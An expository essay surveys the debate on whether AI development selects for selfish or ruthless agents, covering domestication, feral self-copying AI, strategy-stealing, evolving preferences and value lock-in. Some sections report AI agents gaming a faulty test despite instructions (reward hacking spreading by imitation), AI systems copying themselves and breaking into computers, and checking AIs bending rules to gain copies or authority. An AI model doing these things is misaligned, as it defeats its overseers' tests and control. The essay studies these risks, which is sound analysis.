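Boudry and Friederich use "domestication" to mean that humans control reproduction. This control doesn't make the result safe, since people have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could breed AI to kill. The warning about selfish AI would apply if AIs "went feral", copying themselves and competing for computers without human supervision. Boudry and Friederich suggest that even then, very intelligent AIs might plan their own development instead of leaving it to chance.

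Commercial competition doesn't necessarily make a technology more dangerous. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers avoid airlines that crash and governments set strict rules. Pan Am went bankrupt partly because of the security failures that the Lockerbie bombing exposed in 1988. Boudry and Friederich admit that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft, since it has many more uses and engineers don't fully understand how it works. But they don't think either problem would select for selfishness, since breeders produced docile animals without knowing anything about DNA.

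This is a good reply to Hendrycks but a weaker one to Bostrom or Kulveit and colleagues. Domestication gives AIs the traits that their breeders reward, but competition also acts on the breeders. Suppose half of all companies keep people in charge of important decisions and grow by 3% a year, while the other half leave everything to obedient AIs and grow by 5%. After a century, the second half would have about 87% of the business, even if no AI wanted anything for itself. Customers would notice a plane crash, but they might never notice that people had stopped making a company's decisions.

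### Could AI go feral?

The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels revived the debate in April 2026 with a paper on "evolvable AI". They distinguish breeder scenarios, in which people decide what to copy, from ecosystem scenarios, in which nobody does. Tierra, a simulated world of self-copying programs, illustrates the ecosystem scenario. Boudry reports in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that its programs evolved parasites, then parasites of those parasites, and forms of deception.

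Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that current methods of developing AI are becoming more like an ecosystem. One of their examples is the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which coding agents rewrite themselves and the more successful versions produce more offspring. Boudry replies that people still wrote the coding tests that define success. The three scientists also argue that comparing AI to farm animals is misleading, because farmers bred cows for milk, which doesn't help a cow escape, while developers breed AI for intelligence, which could help it escape. Boudry answers that chess programs have become far better than any human player without becoming harder to control.

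Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also disagree with Boudry about freely available AI, which thousands of users can modify for their own purposes. They think this is more like ecology than farming. Boudry compares the users to the many independent breeders who produced today's dogs, and thinks their different tastes make it less likely that all AIs will end up with the same dangerous traits. That seems right if users' tastes differ, but there is no such protection if nearly all users want the same thing, such as an agent that earns money.

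Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, add that breeders can judge complex AI only by its behaviour, so tests may miss rare but catastrophic faults. They cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, and others in which AI systems broke into computers to copy themselves. Such copying removes one of the obstacles to evolution, though it isn't evolution yet.

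In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry responds that breeders have always judged animals by their behaviour. He also denies that today's AIs deceive the way a moth with false eyes on its wings does. The moth's pattern exists because it helped earlier moths survive, whereas a model in use isn't copied more often when it misleads someone.

Selection during development differs because tests decide which models get copied. Suppose 100 models each have a hidden fault, of which 90 are easy to detect and 10 are hard. A test that catches 90% of the easy faults and half of the hard ones leaves 9 easy and 5 hard. If developers build on the models that pass and test again, about 1 easy fault and 2 or 3 hard ones remain. Testing removes most of the faults, but most of those left are hard to detect. Boudry and Friederich object that an AI would already have to be selfish to hide its motives, but faults can survive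 this process without the AI having any motive to hide them.

Everyone in this debate would ban the release of self-copying AI, but they disagree about how bad an escape would be. Müller and colleagues compare attempts to wipe out feral AI to the overuse of antibiotics, because any imperfect method spares the strains that resist it. Boudry expects a long arms race like the one against computer viruses, with loyal AIs hunting feral ones. He notes that parasites rarely kill off their hosts, but acknowledges that humans drove many large animals to extinction. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want regulators to measure how close a system is to evolving on its own, because the line between breeding and ecology is otherwise too vague to enforce.

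### Cheating that spreads by imitation

Bad behaviour can spread quickly among AIs without selection. For *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents. Most had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test, which a correct program would always fail. They had instructions not to bypass the test and to say so if they couldn't complete the task. Agents could cheat by writing code that gave the wrong answer the test expected.

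Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams that shared a record of everyone's work, 94% of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Even when an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 34% of the agents that saw one in the record cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 was an exception, and reported the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it saw an accepted cheat.

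Vaid also built networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each. Every agent could see the work of six neighbours. The share of agents who cheated reached 30% within a few rounds when the honest agents were silent, but stayed at 12% when they posted warnings.

This resembles evolution, except that only the agents' behavior changed. The models stayed the same throughout, and cheaters didn't get more copies than honest agents. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. In another experiment, 70% of agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated again later in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those who hadn't. But when a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, so little of the habit carried over.

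The cheat itself might evolve, as a joke does when people retell the funniest version. That would require several kinds of cheat, with agents copying some more often than others over many rounds. Vaid didn't test for this. Imitation could also turn into selection among models if developers trained new models on work that an automatic check had accepted. Training would then build cheating into the models, so it could persist even if they had no one to imitate. Vaid leaves open whether this would cause lasting harm.

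### What competition has built

Competition also produced nearly everything the pessimists fear losing. Cells that once competed now cooperate in bodies, and people cooperate in groups of millions, partly because groups that worked together beat those that didn't. Kulveit and colleagues themselves note that selection often improves animals' lives by accident. Pain helps animals avoid injury, and the pleasure of company keeps useful groups together. Competing states needed skilled workers and willing soldiers, which gave governments a reason to educate their people.

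Barron, Halina and Klein (2023), in *Transitions in cognitive evolution*, identify five major changes in the design of animal nervous systems. They argue that selection for efficiency or reliability could drive such changes, which then made new kinds of thinking possible. So pressure for efficiency can make minds richer as well as simpler.

Bostrom replies that, because of an observation selection effect, we would see a record of success whatever the odds. This weakens the record as evidence that progress was likely, but the record still shows that competition and worthwhile lives can go together. A more serious problem is that cooperation doesn't always benefit the cooperating parts. Cells routinely die for the good of the body, and most worker ants never reproduce. A network of rented modules could likewise cooperate perfectly and still be the uninhabited society Bostrom describes.

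Curiosity and play are more likely to survive than he allows if new problems keep appearing. Young animals learn through play, and a scientist who enjoys solving puzzles may solve more of them than one who doesn't. Consciousness might last for the same reason, if dealing with unfamiliar situations depends on it. If consciousness is only a by-product of how brains happen to work, a design that uses fewer resources could do without it, and competitors might not notice any difference.

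## Can agents with good values compete with ruthless ones?

Bostrom's eudaemonic agents lose because they spend resources on art and friendship while their rivals spend everything on growth. They could instead grow first and turn to art and friendship later. Whether good values are a lasting handicap depends largely on whether this delay works.

### Copying the winner

The idea comes from a proof about board games. In some games, such as Hex, an extra piece on the board never hurts the player who owns it. Suppose the second player had a strategy that always won. The first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy too. Both players would be certain to win, which is impossible, so no such strategy exists.

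In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2019) discussed competition between people and AI. The assumption is that agents with good values can copy any competitive strategy that others use, and so have no inherent disadvantage. If people controlled 99% of the world's resources and AIs with alien goals controlled 1%, people could use the AIs' methods on a scale 99 times as large, and should end up with about 99% of the influence over the future. People could also gather money, energy and territory before deciding what they wanted, because these are useful for almost any purpose. Christiano did not think the assumption was always true, and listed many ways it might fail.

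Jessica Taylor proved a version of it in *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games*. Her theorem covers games that treat all players alike and always divide the same total among them. Suppose 99 of 100 players form a coalition and know how the last player chooses his moves. If they all choose theirs the same way he does, each of the 100 players can expect an equal share, so the coalition can expect 99% of the total.

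Smaller majorities get a weaker guarantee. A coalition of 60 facing a united group of 40 can copy that group only once, and the remaining 20 players might win nothing, so the theorem guarantees the coalition only half. A minority gets no guarantee. The theorem is therefore reassuring only if people with good values start well ahead. It also assumes that a strategy works equally well for whoever copies it, but a landlocked country can't copy a rival that grew rich by controlling a strait.

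### Expand first, spend later

Carl Shulman had already made a similar argument about space in *Spreading happiness to the stars seems little harder than just spreading* (2012). He imagines two civilisations that start settling the universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill it with people leading happy, interesting lives, while the Locusts only want to expand as fast as possible. Shulman thinks the Eudaimonians would be almost exactly as competitive as the Locusts, because they could expand at nearly full speed until they reached the most distant galaxies, and only then start creating happy lives.

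The Eudaimonians' probes would need extra instructions about what to do at the end, but these might add only a billionth to the enormous amount of information about navigation and engineering that any probe has to carry. The instructions could be as simple as an order to obey messages that arrive later. Since stored data would be a small part of a probe's mass, Shulman suggests that the instructions might slow it by one part in a trillion. After 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light-year behind, or about four days at close to the speed of light. Ordinary bad luck, such as a meteorite impact, would matter far more.

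Hanson said this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. The reply was that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience.

Copying the Locusts would protect the Eudaimonians' share of the universe, but the total might shrink. Suppose that keeping up meant burning every galaxy already reached before each jump outwards. Only the galaxies reached on the last jump would survive. If there were ten jumps of equal length, these would make up 27% of the volume, but with 1,000 jumps, only 0.3%. Shulman expects much less waste, because burning a galaxy gains little once few others are left to win. There would also be very few jumps if probes could go directly from home to every reachable galaxy, as *Eternity in six hours* suggests.

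### Treaties and their limits

In a talk in July 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith looked for where this reasoning fails. He distinguishes between labour, the values that direct it and the things valued. When parents hire a guard to protect their children, the guard does the work, the parents' love directs it, and the children are what the parents value, so they don't have to be good at guarding.

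Carlsmith expects humans to become uncompetitive at almost every kind of work. Human values could still compete if very capable AIs worked on people's behalf and people enjoyed the proceeds. Making AIs pursue good values may be difficult, but Carlsmith sets that problem aside and asks whether good values would handicap even an AI that held them perfectly. He thinks this question is the clearest way to explain why people worry about gradual disempowerment even if every AI does what its owner wants.

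Carlsmith also thinks that writers such as Scott Alexander conflate two problems. In an arms race, both countries would rather have fewer weapons and spend the money on something else. Good values are no special handicap there, because a selfish country loses too, and both would gain from an enforceable treaty. But a treaty can't help against a rival that wants what the treaty would prevent. His main example is agents that want growth and resources for their own sake. He calls them "locusts", though he came to regret the name because it makes them sound like pests.

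In a hypothetical contest, two parties each own a galaxy worth 100 and compete for a third worth the same. Each party's share of the third galaxy is proportional to how much of its own it burns.

| Situation | Good side burns | Rival burns | Good side ends with | Rival ends with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both value their galaxies and sign a treaty | 0 | 0 | 150 | 150 |
| Both value their galaxies but have no treaty | 25 | 25 | 125 | 125 |
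| Rival wants only new territory | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Without a treaty, each burns 25 because burning any more or less would leave it worse off. Both would sign a treaty to avoid this. In the last row, the rival doesn't care about the galaxy it already has, so it burns all of it. If the good side did the same, it would be trading a whole galaxy for half of one, so its best response is to burn nothing and give up the new galaxy. It keeps the galaxy it had, but it will lose the next one in the same way, and the one after that. The rival has no reason to accept a treaty that would give it only half of each.

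Carlsmith admits that he picked this rival so that coordination would fail. An agent that wanted as much territory as possible in the long run would often accept a deal that saved fuel for later, so only a fairly narrow range of goals rules out every agreement. He worries that competition may gradually favour such goals. If agents that care a little more about growth for its own sake grow slightly faster, each generation may care about it more than the last.

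### One per cent faster

Carlsmith imagines a power-maximising agent that burns each galaxy it reaches to get to the next one 1% faster. How much the agent gains by doing this depends on where it and its rivals start. If they start very far apart and can each hold what they reach, the faster one settles about 3% more volume in a given time, because volume grows with the cube of speed (1.01³ ≈ 1.03). In that case, a civilisation that wanted to use its galaxies would lose little to such a rival.

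If both start from the same planet, the faster party gets everywhere first. After traveling a billion light-years, it is 10 million light-years ahead, about four times the distance to the Andromeda galaxy.

In between, the slower party is first to reach a sphere of space around its own starting point. If the starting points are a distance *d* apart and the faster party travels *k* times as fast, this sphere has a diameter of

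2*kd*/(*k*² − 1)

The table gives some examples, ignoring the expansion of the universe and assuming that ships can cross each other's territory.

| Distance between starting points | Sphere if 1% slower | Sphere if a trillionth slower |
|---|---|---|
| 10 light-years | 1,000 light-years | 10 trillion light-years |
| 1 million light-years | 100 million light-years | 10¹⁸ light-years |
| 1 billion light-years | 100 billion light-years | 10²¹ light-years |

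The part of the universe that anyone could ever reach is roughly 30 billion light-years across. When the sphere is much larger than this region, each side gets about half of the region. So a side with a 1% handicap loses almost everything to a rival from a nearby star, but not much to one that starts a billion light-years away. Shulman's handicap of a trillionth hardly matters at any of these distances, though he notes that it would be overwhelming if the race could go on forever.

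A civilisation therefore has more to fear from power-maximising agents that set out from its own planet than from distant aliens. This assumes that burning more resources keeps increasing speed, which would stop being true near the practical speed limit Sandberg describes.

### Other handicaps

Good agents may refuse to copy a strategy that works because it requires lying or breaking promises. Other strategies might cause so much harm that copying them would defeat the purpose of competing, for example if the most productive economy relied on suffering or tyranny. Carlsmith isn't reassured by the success of liberal democracies over the past hundred years, because a century is a short test and people have tried only a few of the possible political systems.

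People with good values may also have vulnerable dependants. Supporting everyone on Earth would take very little of a spacefaring civilisation's resources, since Earth receives only about half a billionth of the Sun's light. But humans need air, food and protection from disease, so an enemy could threaten them in ways that don't work on machines.

Preventing value drift takes resources too, because someone has to check that copies and successors still care about the right things. A rival that doesn't mind what its descendants value can skip these checks, but this advantage may be small. Suppose the checks reduce annual growth from 2% to 1.98%. After 1,000 years, the careless rival is 22% richer, but by then both economies have grown more than 300 million-fold. Physical limits would probably end such fast growth long before the gap became large.

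Some values may be easier to spread by persuasion than others. A rival with an unusually catchy message could win people over instead of outproducing its competitors. Agents with good values couldn't copy this strategy because it depends on the rival's message.

Caution may also be a handicap. If two groups send out probes from the same planet at the same top speed, but one group first spends ten years deciding what it wants, its probes will arrive everywhere ten years after the other group's. Christiano's advice to gain influence now and decide later avoids this delay, but only if the group can send its probes new instructions after they leave.

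Critics also point out that the assumption can fail when the parties can destroy what they are competing for, because their shares no longer add up to a fixed total. Suppose a ruthless party values its own victory at 10 and any other outcome at 0. A good party also values its own victory at 10 and mutual destruction at 0. But it values its rival's victory at 7, because billions of people would still be alive. If neither attacks, each has an even chance of winning. An attack has a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance of destroying both sides.

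The ruthless party values attacking at 6 and peace at 5, so its threat to attack is believable. The good party can expect 4.2 if its rival attacks, 6 if it attacks first and 7 if it surrenders, so it surrenders, and the ruthless party wins without risking anything. The good party can't make the same threat, because everyone knows it would rather lose than risk destroying the world.

Each of these handicaps depends on the rival. A rival that kept its promises or had its own people to protect would share some of them. Carlsmith accepts this, but says it would be very surprising if no possible set of values had an advantage over good ones. In practice, the outcome depends on whether anyone creates agents with those values, or whether such agents evolve.

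### How much would be lost?

One commenter on Carlsmith's talk estimated an 80% chance that defence beats attack in space, and concluded that letting power-maximising agents spread freely would lose only about 20% of the future's value. The commenter acknowledged that the most efficient large structures might be too slow to dodge an attack. A power-maximising agent might also be able to trigger vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state that would destroy everything it reached. The commenter estimated about a 40% chance that something like this is possible, but counted it as a separate danger.

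The 20% estimate seems too low for rivals from the same planet. Strong defence protects whoever arrives first, and an agent that could travel even slightly faster by using more resources would arrive first almost everywhere. The loss is small only if there is also a speed limit that good agents can reach without burning most of what they want to keep.

If power-maximising agents won, something of value might still survive. They would need to build spaceships, outwit rivals and solve unfamiliar problems, so general intelligence would probably persist. Someone at the talk doubted this, suggesting that the most efficient way to consume a galaxy might be a simple blight that copies itself. Carlsmith thought a blight would struggle against intelligent competitors, though it might persist where it never met any.

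He also thinks a power-maximising world could be conscious, if any mind that can model itself and its surroundings is conscious. It could also be varied, with agents constantly adapting to one another as species do. There may be no single best design for them to converge on, since a shark beats a gorilla in the water but loses on land.

Carlsmith is less hopeful about pleasure, beauty and love. Power-maximising agents might cooperate with useful partners, but they would have little reason to be kind to the weak. His underlying worry is that competition can separate two things that usually go together when it rewards only one of them. He is uncertain about the outcome, but thinks it could be bad enough to justify some limits on competition.

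### When preferences evolve

Economists have studied a simpler version of the problem, using models in which preferences evolve. Agents do whatever best satisfies their preferences, but their material payoffs determine how many copies they leave. A love of fairness, for example, spreads only if agents who have it get higher material payoffs.

Unselfish preferences can raise an agent's payoff if other agents can see them. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide $100, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. A responder who cares only about money will accept $1, while one known to hate unfair offers is likely to be offered more.

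This advantage disappears if preferences are hidden and partners meet at random. *Homo Moralis* (Alger and Weibull, 2012) describes earlier models in which selfishness wins under these conditions. Hidden preferences can't change how a partner behaves, so an agent does best by caring only about its own payoff.

Alger and Weibull keep preferences hidden but let similar agents meet more often than chance would predict, as relatives, neighbours and members of the same religion do. Write π(*x*, *y*) for the payoff of playing *x* against *y*. A partly moral agent maximises

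(1 − κ)π(*x*, *y*) + κπ(*x*, *x*)

An agent weighs her own payoff against the payoff she would get if her partner acted as she does. The weight κ on the second payoff runs from 0 for a purely selfish agent to 1 for one who always follows the rule that would be best if everyone followed it. The stable value of κ equals σ, which measures how much more likely an agent is to meet a particular type if she is that type herself.

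Suppose helping adds 6 to the partner's payoff and takes 2 from the helper's. An agent helps if 6κ is more than 2, so helping survives if σ is above one third. It would survive between full siblings, for whom σ is about a half, but not between strangers who meet at random. Probes or uploaded minds that dealt mostly with copies of themselves would have a σ close to 1.

*How Natural Selection Can Create Both Self- and Other-Regarding Preferences* (2013) presents a model in which concern for others evolves when children stay near their parents, and selfishness evolves when they move away. Distant colonies that rarely exchanged settlers might therefore become very cooperative internally. They could still be merciless to outsiders, because this kind of morality depends on meeting others like oneself.

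It is also a narrow kind of morality, since "best" means the highest material payoff. A society of unconscious machines could be perfectly moral by this standard and still contain nothing Bostrom wants to preserve.

Letting agents choose their partners doesn't determine which preferences win. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023) finds that selfish agents can get trapped in arrangements that waste much of what they could have earned together, but that agents who care only about the total payoff aren't certain to win in every game either.

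### Deception and simple rules

In *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences*, Heller and Mohlin (2019) let agents' ability to hide their preferences evolve along with the preferences themselves. Agents meet in random pairs, and each has a level of cunning. More cunning lowers an agent's payoff but gives it a chance of deceiving a less cunning partner. A successful deceiver sees its partner's preferences and can make the partner believe anything about what the deceiver will do. When neither agent is deceived, each sees the other's preferences.

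In nearly all games, every agent in a stable population does whatever maximises the combined payoff to itself and its partner. If they did anything else, mutants could invade by acting like everyone else when paired with non-mutants and cooperating better when paired with each other. Economists call this a secret handshake.

Such cooperation is stable only if cheating doesn't gain too much. In games where agents can punish each other, the gain from cheating must be no more than the smallest value of

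*k*/*q*

over all the higher levels of cunning. Here *k* is how much a level lowers an agent's payoff, and *q* is the chance that an agent at that level deceives one at the lowest level. In the helping example, an agent who accepts help without returning it gains 2. Suppose there is only one higher level of cunning, which lowers an agent's payoff by 1. If it deceives others 40% of the time, *k*/*q* is 2.5 and helping is stable. At 60%, *k*/*q* falls to about 1.7 and cheats can invade.

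When everyone cooperates in this way, they all have the lowest level of cunning, because a higher level would gain them nothing. Heller and Mohlin expect agents to compete to become more cunning only before a population reaches a stable state, or in special games such as rock-paper-scissors, where several levels can coexist. So in this model, stable cooperation removes one of the pressures that might keep a species intelligent, though agents might still need intelligence to deal with the natural world.

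The result depends heavily on the assumption that equally cunning agents can see each other's preferences. A 2015 version of *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences* also considers the opposite assumption and finds that outcomes that are bad for everyone can then be stable. In the helping example, a population in which nobody helped could last indefinitely.

*Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* (DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton) assumes that all preferences are visible, but adds agents that always take the same action whatever their partner wants. In a single game, these agents take over if the others face even a tiny penalty for their extra thinking. Everyone then behaves as selfish agents would.

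With many different games, learning a separate action for each one uses more resources. It can be cheaper to follow one rule everywhere, such as maximising one's own payoff plus α times the partner's. An agent with a positive α is altruistic, and one with a negative α is spiteful. In the game that DiGiovanni and colleagues study, each agent chooses how much effort to make, and *e* measures how much this helps or harms the partner. If all agents follow a rule of this kind, the stable value is

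α = *e*/(2 − *e*)

When effort helps the partner and *e* is 0.5, α is one third. In one version of the game, this altruism raises everyone's payoff from 0.444 to 0.469, out of a possible 0.5. When effort harms the partner and *e* is −0.5, α is −0.2, and this spite lowers everyone's payoff from 0.160 to 0.156.

DiGiovanni and colleagues then simulated small populations that played two such games. If each extra rule carried a large enough penalty, the agents usually settled on a single value of α. They became altruistic when the helpful and harmful games were equally strong and equally common. When 90% of the games were harmful, they became spiteful and earned close to the lowest payoffs in the simulations.

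The penalty for an extra rule had to be 100 to 200 times the penalty for thinking through a best response. DiGiovanni and colleagues admit that this might look unrealistically large, but argue that learning a new habit for every situation could use far more resources than having one general way of deciding. They also disagree with Heller and Mohlin about secret handshakes. A mutant that treats its own kind differently from outsiders needs a more complicated strategy, and the penalty for that complexity can stop it from invading. Spiteful populations could then last even though everyone in them would do better by cooperating.

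## Could a civilisation fix its values and halt its own evolution?

Humans' descendants could plan their own evolution, which no one did for humans. If competition threatens to replace eudaemonic agents with ruthless ones, Bostrom sees only two ways to prevent the replacement. A civilisation could stop ruthless variants from arising, or it could change the conditions of success so that eudaemonic agents thrive.

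### Changing what succeeds

Prevention would work well against random copying errors. Engineers could encrypt the instructions of a self-copying machine so that almost any random change would destroy it. Parents could screen embryos for mutations, and uploads could compare each copy with the original before running it. But prevention would not stop preferences from drifting as minds learned, or change people whose preferences are already ruthless. Bostrom therefore gives prevention only a supporting role, for example through laws against building powerful AI with goals hostile to human values.

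The other remedy is to let ruthless agents exist but make ruthlessness less profitable. A government could forbid uploads from outsourcing their thinking to rented modules, but this would be wasteful, because the modules do many jobs best. Bostrom prefers to tax the renting and subsidise minds of the kind worth preserving. The government could also limit what unconscious systems may own. It wouldn't need to eliminate them all, since many would be harmless or useful. Unconscious robots that owned property might even leave eudaemonic agents richer, if they added enough to total wealth.

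In the earlier example, the eudaemonic agents' wealth grew by 1% a year and their rivals' by 2%. Suppose a government takes 0.5% of the rivals' wealth each year and gives it to the eudaemonic agents. Once the two groups are equally rich, both grow by 1.5% a year, so the eudaemonic agents' share of wealth settles at half instead of falling towards zero. With a tax of 0.9%, it settles at 90%.

Bostrom argues that laws and institutions always help determine who is fit, even when no one intends them to. He uses this to answer the objection that a society that deliberately changes its laws and institutions is propping up the unfit.

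### Why one country couldn't do it alone

The country with the 0.5% tax grows by 1.5% a year. A neighbour with only ruthless agents and no such tax grows by 2%. If they start equally rich, the neighbour is about 136 times as rich after 1,000 years. The first country has stopped selection within its borders, but selection continues between countries, so the first country will eventually have to drop the tax or become irrelevant.

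Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could control evolution, because it would have no outside competitors to overtake it if it grew slowly. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, an alliance of leading powers, a superintelligent machine, or even a moral code that nearly everyone followed and that included ways to enforce itself. A singleton might hardly affect daily life, but it would have to stop anyone inside it from overturning its basic rules, whether or not those rules were good. Bostrom (2006) says in *What is a singleton?* that singletons could be good, bad or neutral.

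The argument assumes that a country must keep up with its neighbours to survive. That may be false if defence is much easier than attack, because a poor country could then keep what it has. Hear This Idea's *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future* lists a defensive advantage as one of three things that might prevent an evolutionary future, along with world government and strong global coordination. So a singleton may not be necessary, although a country that grew slowly would still get less of any unclaimed resources.

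### Copies that don't wear out

A singleton would protect worthwhile lives only as long as it wanted to. Past governments have changed their aims partly because rulers die and their successors want different things. *AGI and lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could remove this cause of change. It concludes that institutions run by AGI could pursue almost any set of values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

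By one definition, a feature of the world is locked in once most of the outcomes that used to be likely are no longer likely. *What is lock in* gives a narrower definition by Riedel, which requires an AGI singleton whose values never change. The first definition, which is broader, also covers a world that several powers share.

Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill, describes how a civilisation might fix its values. A dominant power trains an AGI to understand a constitution and to want to enforce it. The AGI controls the police and the army, whose robots obey the constitution and stop anyone from building robots that don't. The power stores copies of the AGI in several places. As the AIs in daily use learn and change, the power restarts a stored copy to check that their goals are still the same. MacAskill compares this to the US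 Supreme Court calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what they meant.

The copies can be almost perfectly reliable even if the hardware is not. Suppose the AGI takes up a trillion bits, and each bit in each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping in any year. Once a year, a machine compares the copies bit by bit and sets each one to the majority value. With three copies, an error survives only if the same bit flips in at least two copies in the same year. For each bit, the chance of that is about 3 × (10⁻⁶)², or 3 in a trillion.

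| Copies | Expected errors per year | Average wait for an error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 million | 30 seconds |
| 3 | 3 | 4 months |
| 5 | 0.00001 | 100,000 years |
| 7 | 3.5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 29 billion years |

With seven copies, the chance of no errors in a billion years is about 97%. But copies, like settlements, can fail together. If a flaw in the machine that compares them has a one-in-a-million chance each year of corrupting every copy, the AGI will last only about a million years on average, however many copies there are.

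Exact copying could also protect intelligence, because a digital mind that copied itself without errors would have no mutations. It could keep the ability to solve new problems through a million years in which it never met one. Its owners might still delete that ability to save resources.

### What copying can't preserve

A rule's meaning can change even if its wording is preserved perfectly. The US Constitution has banned "cruel and unusual punishments" in the same words since 1791. In 1989 the Supreme Court ruled that the ban allowed states to execute people for murders they committed at 16 or 17, but in 2005 it ruled that the ban prohibited this.

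A stored AGI could settle such disputes, but it would first have to learn about things that didn't exist when its makers trained it. Suppose the constitution protects "persons" and someone asks whether a network of rented modules counts as one. The AGI's answer might depend on who briefed it and what they left out. An AGI that never learned anything new would avoid this problem, but it couldn't govern a changing world.

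Hanson doubts that immortality makes values stable. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, an Overcoming Bias review of MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, he points out that firms, cities and nations can last indefinitely, yet their values often change a great deal. Software doesn't age either, but people keep changing it, and it tends to stop working properly over time. These comparisons show that a long life isn't enough to keep values stable. They are weaker against a plan that regularly restarts the original to run checks, because a firm can't do the same with its founder.

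The checks could fail if the AIs that run them have goals of their own. If some of these AIs interpreted the rules in ways that gave themselves more copies or authority, selection would begin again inside the institution meant to stop it. The plan also depends on giving the first AGI the right goals. Nobody yet knows how to do this reliably, and every copy would share any mistake.

Disasters, inventions and foreign enemies have overturned many regimes that seemed secure. MacAskill expects such shocks to become rarer. Advanced AI could predict most of them, and inventions would stop upsetting the balance of power once there was nothing important left to invent. A world government would have no foreign enemies. Even if he is right, a regime would first have to survive a period in which technology changed faster than ever before.

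Holden Karnofsky has argued that AI could make societies stable for billions of years, but he considers this claim a weak point in his case and calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy" (*Weak point in “most important century”*, Cold Takes).

### How a short advantage could become permanent

A government wouldn't need the technology for permanent control when it took power. MacAskill imagines a world government that can make itself secure for 10 years. It uses that time to become secure for another 20, then for another 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

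If the first period lasted ten years and each one after it were twice as long as the last, the government would need to survive 27 periods to last a billion years. A 99% chance of surviving each period would give it a 76% chance of lasting that long, while a 90% chance would give it only a 6% chance. Many dictatorships have failed to survive periods as short as the first few. The later periods would require the government to be as safe over millions of years as it once was over ten, which is unprecedented.

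MacAskill is mainly concerned with what he calls persistent path-dependence, in which events that could easily have gone differently affect how good the future is for as long as civilisation lasts. This can happen even if society keeps changing. For example, a world led by the United States might change enormously over a million years and still differ from one that China had led.

Other technologies could have the same effect without a world government. A religious zealot could edit his own mind so that no evidence would shake his faith. Parents could choose their children's moral views. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances as older scientists die and a new generation takes over, and MacAskill thinks moral progress may work the same way. If so, moral progress could end once each generation was able to design the next.

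He estimates that the variance in how good the future will be, a measure of how much remains undecided, will fall by about a third this century. He expects most of the fall to come from causes other than human extinction or AI taking control. The estimate is a personal judgement, and he says he isn't confident that the events it depends on will happen.

Part of his case is that extinction would change less than people assume. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks another species would more likely than not eventually build a civilisation. If none did, he thinks there is about a 50% chance that aliens would settle our part of space. If both chances are 50%, the chance that human extinction would leave the region empty is only one in four. His first guess seems optimistic, since large animals had enough oxygen for 400 million years before any of them built a civilisation.

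### Rulers who never die

The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2005), explains why totalitarian governments have not lasted. Their survival depends on the next leader being as committed as the last. But as long as freer countries exist, a totalitarian state must let its future leaders learn from those countries or fall dangerously behind, and what the leaders learn weakens their commitment. Caplan is therefore especially worried by technology that solves the succession problem and by movement towards world government.

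A singleton run by an AGI would combine the two. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s and filling the army, the police and the Politburo with copies of himself. A later dictator might not need secret police, because he could design citizens who would never want to rebel. MacAskill also thinks that the people with the best chance of becoming world dictators are unusually likely to be sadistic or psychopathic.

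Even a democratic world government would remove the safeguard of being able to move to a country with a different government. In the Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan case against world government*, the legal scholar Ilya Somin argues that people harmed by its policies could not "vote with their feet". He also expects voters to know even less about what a world government does than about what their national governments do.

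Fixing values with good intentions could also produce a disaster. A world government that fixed its morality in 1700 would probably have made slavery permanent, and its founders might have thought they were protecting decent values. In a February 2026 interview with Wiblin, MacAskill warned that locking in today's best guesses could make errors we can't see yet permanent.

In his 2022 book, MacAskill suggested that humanity might spend centuries debating what makes a good society before it did anything irreversible. In the meantime, some institution would have to keep the peace and stop any one culture from taking over. He calls this the lock-in paradox, because people have to fix some rules to keep the rest open. Hanson replies that a power strong enough to do this would also be strong enough to impose its own values. He thinks competition might also make values converge eventually, but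 that central control would do it much faster.

### Too little competition

In the Overcoming Bias post *Beware Competent World Govt*, Hanson also worries that a world government might decay, forbid space settlement or commit "civilizational suicide".

On his blog, Overcoming Bias, he compares the last of these to a person whose mood changes every month. To live for 83 years, the person has to get through about 1,000 months without a suicidal mood. A reader calculated that a world government would have a 26% chance of lasting 10,000 years if its annual risk of destroying itself equalled the suicide rate for individuals, about 13 in 100,000.

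Other readers objected that a government has safeguards that an individual lacks, such as elections spread over several years. No suicidal cult has ever taken over a country. They also argued that war between states is the most likely cause of mass death, and that a world government could end such wars. These are good objections to the rate, but they don't remove the problem, because a singleton that lasts a billion years must avoid a fatal decision throughout and has nobody outside to correct it.

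A competent government could fail less obviously. Hanson invented futarchy, a system in which voters choose goals and betting markets predict which policies will achieve them. He thinks it might govern far better than existing systems. But if voters gave such a government the goals of preserving itself and keeping everyone happy, it might suppress all its rivals while a contented population shrank towards extinction.

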